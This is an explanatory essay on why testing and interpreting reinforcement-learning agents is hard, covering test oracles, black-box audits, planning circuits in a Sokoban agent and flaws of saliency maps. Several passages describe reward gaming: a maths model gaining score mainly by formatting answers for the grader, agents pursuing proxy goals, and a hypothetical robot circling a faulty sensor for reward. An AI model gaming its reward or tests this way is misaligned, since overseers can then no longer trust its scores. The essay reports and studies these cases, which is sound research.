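# How the Opacity of Reinforcement-Learning Agents Limits What Tests Can Show

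## How a reinforcement-learning agent decides, and what a test of it measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible in some environment. The environment may be a video game, a simulated road, a robot's surroundings, or a computer with files and a web browser. The reward is a number that the designers assign to outcomes, such as scoring points or fixing a software bug. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, walking robots and driving systems, and AI companies now use it to train language models that carry out tasks with tools.

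Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rules a reinforcement-learning agent uses to choose its actions. These rules are encoded in a neural network with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. People mostly find out whether the agent is competent or safe by running it and watching what it does. The conclusions these runs can support depend on how the agent chooses an action and how testers judge the result.

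### Policy, return and action value

An agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the angles of a robot's joints, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward. The rule that turns an observation into an action is called the policy, written π. In modern systems, a neural network computes it. A complete run is called an episode.

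MountainCar, a small standard benchmark, has all of these parts. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It observes two numbers, its position and its velocity, and it can push left, push right or coast. In the usual version, every step subtracts one point until the car reaches the top, so a quicker climb scores better. The car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum, but it gets no reward along the way for doing so.

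Training therefore has to credit an action with what happens later. It does so through the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from the present step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The goal of training, as He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, formalise it, is the policy with the highest expected value of this sum. The action value applies the same idea to a single choice:

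$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Suppose pushing left now gets the car to the top in 100 steps and pushing right gets it there in 120. With γ at 0.99, the two action values are about −63.4 and −70.1. A deep Q-network, one common kind of agent, estimates this value for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its output contains only the two estimates, with no information about momentum.

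Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to a high return more probable and the rest less probable. With either method, the result depends heavily on chance, because training starts from random weights and the agent encounters different situations each time. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) note in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that two runs of the same training typically produce policies that behave differently.

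### Language models as agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its weights assign a probability to every possible next token, which already makes it a policy. Developers first train it to imitate a great deal of text and then apply reinforcement learning. In the older form of this reinforcement learning, an episode lasts one step. The model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score, often from a second model that predicts human preferences. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the newer form, in which an episode lasts many steps. The model's actions now include tool calls, such as a web search or a move in a simulated world, and each call either brings back information or changes the environment. The reward comes from the task, for instance from whether the agent's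 code passes automatic checks.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from a text adventure. The agent issues the command "go south", and the game returns a numerical reward and a sentence that places the agent in front of a garden. The sentence describes only part of the game's state, so the agent has to act on incomplete information, as a driving agent does when a lorry blocks its view.

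Rewards can be very sparse. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment returns only one number after a whole run of many turns, a score between 0 and 1 for how far the agent completed the task. An agent that fixed a bug by finding the cause would earn the same reward as one that fixed it by a lucky guess, and training would strengthen both habits alike.

### The parts of a test

Betten and colleagues define a test case for an agent as a starting state of the environment plus a key that fixes all the simulator's random events. The tester runs the policy from that state, records every state, action and reward in order, and applies a rule that returns pass or fail. Software engineers call such a rule a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The score summarises the results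 of many cases.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) measured three agents this way, each on 1,000 randomly generated starting configurations, before searching for failures with more sophisticated methods.

| Agent | Weights | Starting conditions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 134,000 | Position and velocity of the car | Car does not pass the target position within 200 steps | 1.1% |
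| BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot | 690,000 | 15 numbers, including the terrain | Robot falls within 300 steps | 1.6% |
| Driving agent in CARLA, a city traffic simulator | 1.5 million | 66 numbers: route, weather, the car's own state, other vehicles | Collision, or destination not reached within 200 steps | 7.2% |

A pass means only that the agent did not meet the test's definition of failure. The two-legged robot's task is to walk forward over rough ground, but it would pass if it stood still for 300 steps, because it would not fall. A failure can also mislead, because some starting conditions make success impossible. In their later searches, Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a separately trained, more reliable policy succeeded in the same case.

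A collision is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell whether an agent that arrived safely also drove well, because in most environments nobody knows the best possible behaviour. Barr and colleagues observe that where no specification settles the matter, the last resort is human judgement. As a substitute, He and colleagues train a second agent, the challenger, on records of the first agent's test runs, and flag every starting state from which the challenger earns more reward. This reveals room for improvement even though nobody knows the optimum. If the challenger never earns more reward, they take that as confirmation that the first agent is close to optimal. This seems generous, because the challenger learned from the first agent's records and may share its blind spots. The test also judges behaviour by the reward function from training, so any flaw in that function carries over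 to the test.

Developers of language-model agents use different terms for much the same parts of a test. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a test case is a task, each attempt at it is a trial, and the oracle is a grader, which may be code, another language model or a person. The guide distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome it produces. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Graders make mistakes too. On one flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but the test as written scored it as a failure.

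Such agents also vary from run to run, so a single trial shows little about how reliable they are. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), and a company whose customers expect the same service every time will care about the lower figure.

### Black-box and white-box tests

A black-box test uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also uses the inside of the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists what white-box access includes: the weights, the activations (the values that pass through the network while it computes), the gradients (how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly) and the freedom to train the model further. There are many forms of partial access between the two, such as seeing the probabilities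 a model assigns to its possible outputs. The paper treats knowledge of the training data, code and documentation as a separate kind of access, because a tester can have either that knowledge or the weights without the other.

Much testing is black-box, partly from necessity. The challenger method of He and colleagues needs only records of states, actions and rewards, so a tester can apply it to an agent that another company owns and keeps closed. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that the known outside audits of leading proprietary models had also relied on black-box access, with at most limited documentation. They compare such an auditor to someone judging software without reading or modifying its source code.

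The comparison is fair for black-box tests, but an agent's weights are harder to interpret than a program's source code. A tester who obtains the CARLA agent's weights has 1.5 million numbers, none labelled with a meaning such as "distance to the car ahead".

### Why passing cases say little about the others

A test samples an agent's behaviour. If each of the 66 numbers that set up a CARLA drive could take only ten values, there would be 10⁶⁶ possible starting conditions. Kang and colleagues tried 1,000 in their random test. To draw conclusions about the rest, a tester has to assume something about the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

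Engineers routinely assume, often with good reason, that untested cases will resemble tested ones. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recounts a 1992 argument by the computer scientist John Rushby that this assumption is harder to justify for software. An engineer can load a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the whole will hold, because the physics is continuous and a slightly heavier lorry bends the deck only slightly more. Software lacks this continuity, since one changed digit can send a program down a different branch. Rushby therefore saw little reason to suppose that untested runs resemble tested ones.

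Software testers still extrapolate from their results, relying on assumptions about the system under test. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008) explain in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications* that every testing method makes such assumptions, since an erratic or "diabolic" system could pass any set of tests and fail afterwards. A common assumption is the uniformity hypothesis, under which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and supposes that if one member of a group passes, all of them do. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) gives the example of a car's braking system, where the tester splits each input into ranges and tries one value from each. A pass at 57 km/h might then count as a pass for every speed between 50 and 60 km/h.

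With ordinary software, the tester can read the code to check whether it is reasonable to treat a range of inputs as one group. If the braking code switches to a different calculation above 55 km/h, anyone who reads that line will see that 50 to 60 km/h is the wrong group and will test speeds on both sides of 55. Gaudel and Le Gall note that analysis of the source code can confirm some of their assumptions before any test runs. A person with a particular doubt can usually find the relevant code, although nobody reads every line of a large program and many bugs survive review.

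A trained network has no such lines. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the consequences for aviation. Certifying flight software depends on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, but humans cannot interpret network weights, so they cannot trace requirements to them. Certifiers also measure how much of the code the tests exercise, to find untested behaviour. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. The engineers report that the EU's aviation safety agency will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and that its guidance does not yet fully address reinforcement learning.

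An agent's choice of action can change abruptly, as the program's output can, even though most neural networks compute a continuous function of their inputs and so might seem closer to the bridge. If the action values for left and right are −63.4 and −63.5, a tiny change in the observation can reverse their order. The car then pushes the other way, and every later observation in the episode differs. The outcome can differ too, and without a readable rule the tester does not know which observations are close to such a reversal.

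Böhme's statistical answer to Rushby is that random sampling can support an estimate of how often failures occur, without assuming continuity, provided that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. A tester often most needs to know whether this condition holds, because real roads and customers are not drawn from the simulator's random generator.

### What people infer from a test

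Testers usually want to use test results to predict how the agent will behave in situations nobody tried. The uniformity hypothesis is meant to support this inference. For the driving agent, that means using 1,000 simulated drives to predict how it will behave on other routes, in other weather, and eventually on real streets.

People also infer aims from behaviour. Suppose a driving agent stops at every red light in its tests. Its policy may respond to the light, or to the cars ahead, which always stop at red lights in the simulator. Both policies earn the same reward and pass the same tests, but only the first would stop for a red light at an empty junction. Stopping for the cars ahead is a proxy goal, an aim that earns the same reward as the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem in fairness audits, where a system can satisfy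 a simple statistical test for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test can make the problem worse by correcting the outputs on the test cases and leaving the reasoning unchanged.

The remaining inference is that a result from the tested version still holds for the next one. Developers save an agent many times during training, and each saved version, or checkpoint, is in effect a different policy. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in use, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting. Learning systems may adapt in ways that end up "weakening their original safety profile", according to the agency's roadmap, which Military Aerospace quotes in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA's initial approvals will focus on learned systems. Makers of language-model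 agents replace their models too often for that approach, and Anthropic's guide recommends keeping a set of regression tests, made up of tasks the agent already handles, and rerunning them whenever something changes. When a programmer edits ordinary software, the list of changed lines gives some idea of which old results still hold. Further training can change every weight in the network, and a list of those changes would be as unreadable as the weights.

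## Why the trained network does not reveal its reasons

Anyone who has an agent's weights can replay every calculation behind a decision. But those calculations are arithmetic, and a tester needs an explanation such as "it turns left because the right-hand corridor is a dead end". Several features of reinforcement learning make such an explanation hard to work out.

Some of the most thorough attempts to find a trained network's reasons concern agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game on a small grid. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Playing well seems to require planning. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network design called the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which plays Sokoban very well despite having no built-in planning procedure or game simulator. The usual version has three layers, all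 of which it updates three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, whose cells correspond to the squares of the board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights and released it for others to study.

### Computation without labelled parts

A network's weights come without labels, and its internal units are hard to label. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that a single unit of a language model often responds to several concepts, so a label that fits the unit on one input may be wrong on another.

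One concept can also be spread across many units. In the Sokoban network, 20 channels carry information about where boxes will go, although a box can move in only four directions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that this duplication lets plans spread across the board faster and keeps moves due soon apart from moves due much later. It also makes the network harder to inspect, because a researcher who switches off one channel and sees no change cannot conclude that the channel was irrelevant. Other channels may have made up for it.

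### What an action value leaves out

Suppose a warehouse robot stands at a junction, and its network estimates Q at 4.1 for "left" and 4.0 for "right". It goes left. Delivering a parcel earns 5 points, and the discount factor is 0.98 per step. Very different circumstances can produce these two numbers:

| Why "left" scores higher | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The left route is one step shorter | Delivery after 10 steps: 5 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 4.1 | Delivery after 11 steps: 5 × 0.98¹¹ ≈ 4.0 |
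| The left route is safer | 8 steps, 96% chance of arriving: 0.96 × 5 × 0.98⁸ ≈ 4.1 | 8 steps, 94% chance of arriving: 0.94 × 5 × 0.98⁸ ≈ 4.0 |
| The left route leads to a faulty sensor that pays 0.1 points per step for circling past it | Circling for ever from step 10: 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ ÷ (1 − 0.98) ≈ 4.1 | Delivery after 11 steps: about 4.0 |
| The estimate for "right" is wrong | Delivery after 10 steps: about 4.1 | Delivery after 9 steps, truly worth about 4.2, which the network puts at 4.0 |

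An action value is an average over everything that might follow the action, so it does not show which outcomes went into it. At this discount factor, receiving 0.1 points per step forever has the same value as a single reward of 5 points. The robot that will deliver and the robot that will circle the sensor therefore have the same estimate for "left".

A test at this junction records "left" in all four cases, but the robots should behave differently under other conditions. If the left corridor were two steps longer, the robot with the shorter route should turn right. If the sensor were repaired, the circling robot should lose its reason to go left, while the others should still turn left. Further tests could distinguish these robots, but only if the tester had already considered a faulty sensor as a possible reason. An agent that outputs action probabilities instead of values reveals even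 less, because its output need not show how much reward it expects.

### Reward and self-made experience

Looking for the reward inside the network may not reveal the agent's aim, because the reward serves only to adjust the weights during training, and the finished network can act without any copy of it. The Sokoban agent, for example, lost 0.1 points for every step in training, which made long routes worse than short ones. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's internal signals for a route do not reflect the route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the network builds candidate routes one square at a time and the shorter one tends to connect first.

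Researchers tested how the network chooses between routes by altering its memory at the start of a level. When they added a 13-square route and a 7-square route, each with two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, this agent would look exactly like one that takes the number of steps into account.

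The agent's training data are harder to inspect, too. A network that learns to label photographs uses a collection that anyone can look through before training starts. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own examples by acting, and they change as it learns. If the warehouse robot underrates the right-hand corridor, for example, it may rarely go there and so collect little experience that could correct the error. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda discussed the difficulty in *200 COP in MI*, part of a list of open problems begun in December 2022. Whether an action is a good idea depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so what it needs to learn keeps changing. Nanda expected such agents to be harder to reverse-engineer than other networks, and guessed that they would contain "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early in training and later became useless. He noted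 that reinforcement learning was not his specialty.

Trial and error can also produce strategies that nobody taught or foresaw. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the Sokoban agent often walks in circles at the start of a level. The network updates its plan at every step, so circling gives it more computation before a push that the agent cannot undo. The plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Because the agent loses points with every step, an observer without access to the plan would have had good reason to think the circling wasted moves.

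### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can sometimes work out what a network is doing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as trying to identify the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a network's behaviour. The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, so two published explanations of a network may differ greatly in how much they explain.

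Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know whether a DRC agent really plans or only behaves as if it did. They began by guessing what a planning agent would have to track. For each square of the board, it might represent the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They chose this approach over saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affect the output, because reading such maps can be subjective.

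The team trained linear probes to look for this information. These are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activations. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, and had only 160 weights, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. The team scored the probes by F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a classifier has no false alarms and no misses. For the four directions of box pushes, probes on the middle layer scored 0.91 to 0.93, while probes given only the raw contents of the square scored 0 to 0.31. For the agent's own movements, the middle-layer probes scored 0.82 to 0.83. The team also tested whether the agent stores its next ten actions as a list. Probes for that list did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, and the team rejected the idea.

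Next, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board and watched them change from one internal update to the next. The arrows joined into routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the first route pushed a box down into a corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from squares it needed to reach. Over the next few updates, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. When the agent was made to stand still for five steps before acting, its decoded plans became more accurate. On 200 levels designed so that short-sighted pushes would fail, the agent solved none when it had to act at once and the vast majority when it had extra time. The arrows often contained mistakes, and the researchers treat the pictures as qualitative evidence.

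The strongest evidence came from changing the plan. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. If the arrows were the agent's plan, the agent should then have taken the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
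|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns of similar strength worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network at all. In the first layer, the box patterns did less than twice as well as random ones. Disturbance alone is a much weaker explanation for the third-layer result, where box patterns worked 80.6% of the time and random ones 4.1%.

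The intervention matters because a probe can find information that the network does not use. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers, although the task needs no planning. In a 2024 study of the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues tested both what probes could predict and whether the agent used that information. One probe predicted which box the agent would push next with an F1 of 0.74, but when the activations were edited to change the probe's answer, the agent's behaviour changed to match only 5.5% of the time. For box directions, the figures were 0.86 and 49%.

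### The algorithm behind the plan

These experiments establish that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but not how the network constructs it. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues set out to explain the construction in the network with 1.29 million weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The algorithm they describe works as follows:

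1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent place the first marks of a route beside them.
2. Other weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend routes more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extended the route now carry these values back along it and erase it, which lets an alternative route grow.
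4. If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for the different directions suppress one another until the strongest remains.
5. A further set of channels picks out the move due at the agent's own square, and the last part of the network turns this into an action.

The team tested the account by altering the parts of the network it describes. Erasing what the 59 path channels remembered from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the team also erased a random 37 of them, and performance still fell by 41.3%. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases. When the team made the negative values at a wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall, as the account predicts. In a larger sample, this edit stopped a route from being erased in 85% of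 cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in channels for moves due soon, where negative values have other uses.

The account of the mechanism also gave the researchers grounds for a prediction about untested levels unlike those in training. The network had learned on 10 × 10 boards, and on a zigzag-shaped level it failed once the board was larger than 15 × 15. Test results alone would have shown only that it failed. In the path channels, the researchers saw that the signal for a route faded as the route grew longer. They multiplied the weights that maintain this signal by 1.2, and the agent then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25.

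Yet the explanation is incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. They could not label 21 of the channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, and the explanation does not cover when or how it switches. The most serious gap for testing is that the agent sometimes chooses a different plan, for no apparent reason, when the shape of an obstacle changes slightly or the agent is moved by one square.

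Researchers also disagree about how to describe their findings. Bush and colleagues see signs that the agent evaluates its plans, because it abandons bad ones. The 2024 study looked for a number inside the network that rated each complete plan and found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not compare finished plans. *Path Channels* offers a middle position, in which the strength of the signal along a route acts as a crude rating while the route is still growing.

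Nanda had listed a small agent of this design as an open problem. By 2025, after several studies and a channel-by-channel inspection, researchers could describe most of its planning. They also found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starts, so the algorithm is not a quirk of one training run. A simple automatic method found many of the path channels in those networks, which suggests that analyzing a second agent of this kind would take less work than analyzing the first.

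### Larger networks

The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, slightly fewer than the 1.5 million in the CARLA driving agent that Kang and colleagues tested, so size alone does not rule out this kind of analysis for a driving agent. But the Sokoban network was unusually easy to analyze because its channels correspond to the squares of the board, and a researcher can lay them over a picture of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other designs and games may lead to different algorithms.

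Language models are far larger than the Sokoban network. The largest one whose internal features Hanna and Ameisen analysed, a version of Qwen-3, has 14 billion weights, about 11,000 times as many. They used auxiliary networks to translate its activity into more readable features, each meant to stand for one concept and most of them inactive at any moment. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", a model must already represent "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model usually wrote "an", and features for "accountant" were active before it did so. Switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. This work is careful, but it explains much less of the model's behaviour than the Sokoban studies explain of their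 agent's.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to play tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose a best move on 27% to 76% of boards, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the original models when they had to use the same answer format. In the best model, training mainly strengthened features that can be read directly off the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, even though the scores suggest that the models had learned strategy. The model still represented threats and forced wins only weakly, and symmetry barely at all. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, it chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. A black-box test could also have revealed this inconsistency, provided that someone had thought to compare such boards.

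Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a model with 1.5 billion weights through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics problems. The features that grew the most were for arithmetic symbols and layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. When the researchers added these features to the original model without training it, its score on correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Its accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so much of the early gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them. With 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so training on the reward eventually improved the model's mathematics too.

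Even when researchers correctly identify an algorithm inside an agent, that algorithm may not determine what the agent does. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, has a 15-layer network that learned from games the engine played against itself. Earlier researchers had shown that this network looks ahead by representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but ended up choosing a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted towards safe play, and the winning move was usually a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the activations away from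 safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The training objective does not seem to be at fault. The search that supplied the network's training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so these positions had probably never come up in training. The full engine, which adds its own search to the network's suggestions, also finds the winning moves if it has enough time, but in most of these puzzles the network alone played a quiet move instead of the winning sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues cannot yet say exactly how the preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. Someone who had found the look-ahead circuit and confirmed by intervention that it works would have wrongly expected the network to play the sacrifice.

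## Explanations generated after training, and how often they mislead

Inspecting a network channel by channel, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent, is too slow for most people who want to know why an agent acted as it did. They usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision produced by a separate method after training. A language model's chain of thought is different because the model writes it as part of its own output. Most post-hoc methods run quickly on a trained agent and produce pictures or sentences that are easy to understand, but there is much less evidence that these explanations are true.

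### The main kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Most explain the policy as a whole, many of them by building or copying it in a readable form, such as a decision tree. Another 90 explain single actions, most often with a saliency map. Of the 238 papers that deal directly with explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with another method's, and only 55 include a user study.

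Four kinds of explanation show how different the methods can be:

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | One observation, and the agent's outputs or gradients | A heat map of the parts of the observation that most affect the output |
| Predicted future rewards | One observation, and a value network retrained to predict rewards step by step | A chart or sentence giving the reward the agent expects at each coming step |
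| Similar past episode | One observation, and recordings from the agent's training | A video of what the agent did after a similar observation |
| Description of the next action | One observation, and the action the agent chooses | A sentence naming that action |

A description of the next action only puts into words what a log of the agent's moves would show. Predicted rewards add more information because they can differ between agents with the same action value, such as the warehouse robot that delivers its parcel and the one that circles a faulty sensor.

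*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The method replaces each value with a list of the discounted rewards the agent expects at successive steps. The list is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down. In the warehouse example, the delivering robot would have a single entry of about 4.1 at step 10, while the circling robot would have a long run of entries that start at about 0.08 and slowly shrink.

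The entries in the list are still the network's own predictions, so they would not reveal that the robot's estimate for "right" is wrong. Researchers also cannot recover the list from an existing action value, because many different lists have the same sum. Towers and colleagues therefore retrain the agent's value network, using the original agent as its teacher. The agents' scores barely fell on Atari console games, a long-standing benchmark. But the explanation then describes the retrained agent, which can have different reasons for its actions than the original even when their scores are similar.

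### How a saliency map is computed

A well-known recipe comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It measures how much the network's output changes when a small part of the screen is out of focus:

1. Take the current frame of the game, reduced to 80 × 80 grey pixels, and record the raw score that the network gives each action. The network later converts these scores into action probabilities.
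2. Make a blurred copy of the frame.
3. Choose a pixel and blend the blurred copy into the original around it, most strongly at the pixel itself and more weakly further away.
4. Run the network on the blended frame, leaving all earlier frames unchanged, and record the new scores.
5. Compute the pixel's saliency from the difference between the old scores $u_a$ and the new scores $u'_a$:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (u_a - u'_a)^2$$

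6. Repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 positions, then enlarge the result to the size of the screen and lay it over the picture as a colour.

Suppose the scores for left, right and stay are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 0, the ball's saliency is 0.5. If blurring the paddle changes them to 3, 1 and 0, the paddle's saliency is also 0.5, although blurring the paddle makes "left" more likely and blurring the ball makes it less likely. If blurring a corner of the screen raises all three scores by 1, the corner's saliency is 1.5. But this blur doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores.

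Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to leave out such irrelevant highlights. On a chessboard, it removes one piece at a time and recomputes the value of every move. It converts the values into probabilities and takes $\Delta p$, the drop in the probability of the chosen move. It also measures how much the other moves' probabilities have shifted relative to one another, $D$, and combines the two:

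$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

If removing a piece lowers the chosen move's probability by 0.5 but leaves the relative probabilities of the other moves unchanged, the piece scores 0.67. The score falls to 0.29 if removing the piece also changes those relative probabilities enough to make $D$ equal 4.

The team tested 40 experienced chess players on puzzles, with and without saliency maps for the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with SARFA maps. Two older types of map lowered the score, to 41% with the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 25% with the other. But the experiment measured whether a map helps people find a good move. A map could help by marking the pieces a chess teacher would point to, even if Stockfish chose the move for other reasons.

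### Why blurring the ball does not move it

Methods also differ in how they alter the image. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four that cover patches of the screen, blur them or apply random masks, all without changing what is happening in the game.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), the best-known criticism of saliency maps for agents, argues that blurring part of the screen produces images that could not occur in play. A game keeps an internal state, which includes the positions of the ball and the paddle, and a drawing routine turns that state into the pixels the network receives. If a researcher moves the ball in the game's state, the routine draws a picture that could occur in play. Blurring alters the picture after it is drawn, and no position of the ball produces a smudge. The network's training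 probably never included one, so its response to a smudge may have little to do with how it plays.

Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as making the policy less certain of where the ball is. But a network that has never seen a blurred patch might not process it as a person would, and could treat it as a different object or as an empty screen. Even if they are right, the map shows what happens when the ball is hard to see, while a tester usually wants to know what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else.

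Methods that generate whole alternative pictures can fail in a similar way. Saulières reproduces an example from the maze game Ms. Pacman, where such a method had to show a situation in which the agent would have gone left instead of right. The picture it produced did not include the character Ms. Pacman.

### Testing the stories people tell about agents

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims that used saliency maps as evidence about agents, and found 46 in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, not just a description of where it was "looking". Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those it was saliency maps from additional runs. Some claims were impossible to test. For instance, one paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation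 that would disprove this.

The team then tested three explanations of its own agents. The first was a famous one about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Once the wall has a tunnel through it, the ball can get behind the wall and remove many bricks quickly. Strong agents often make tunnels, and observers had concluded that the agents aim for them. A saliency map that was bright around a tunnel seemed to confirm this.

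To check, the researchers used ToyBox, a remake of several Atari games with editable internal state. They mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. It did not, even when the researchers also mirrored the ball and the paddle. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient towards the left and more salient towards the right, which showed that the map depended on the tunnel's position.

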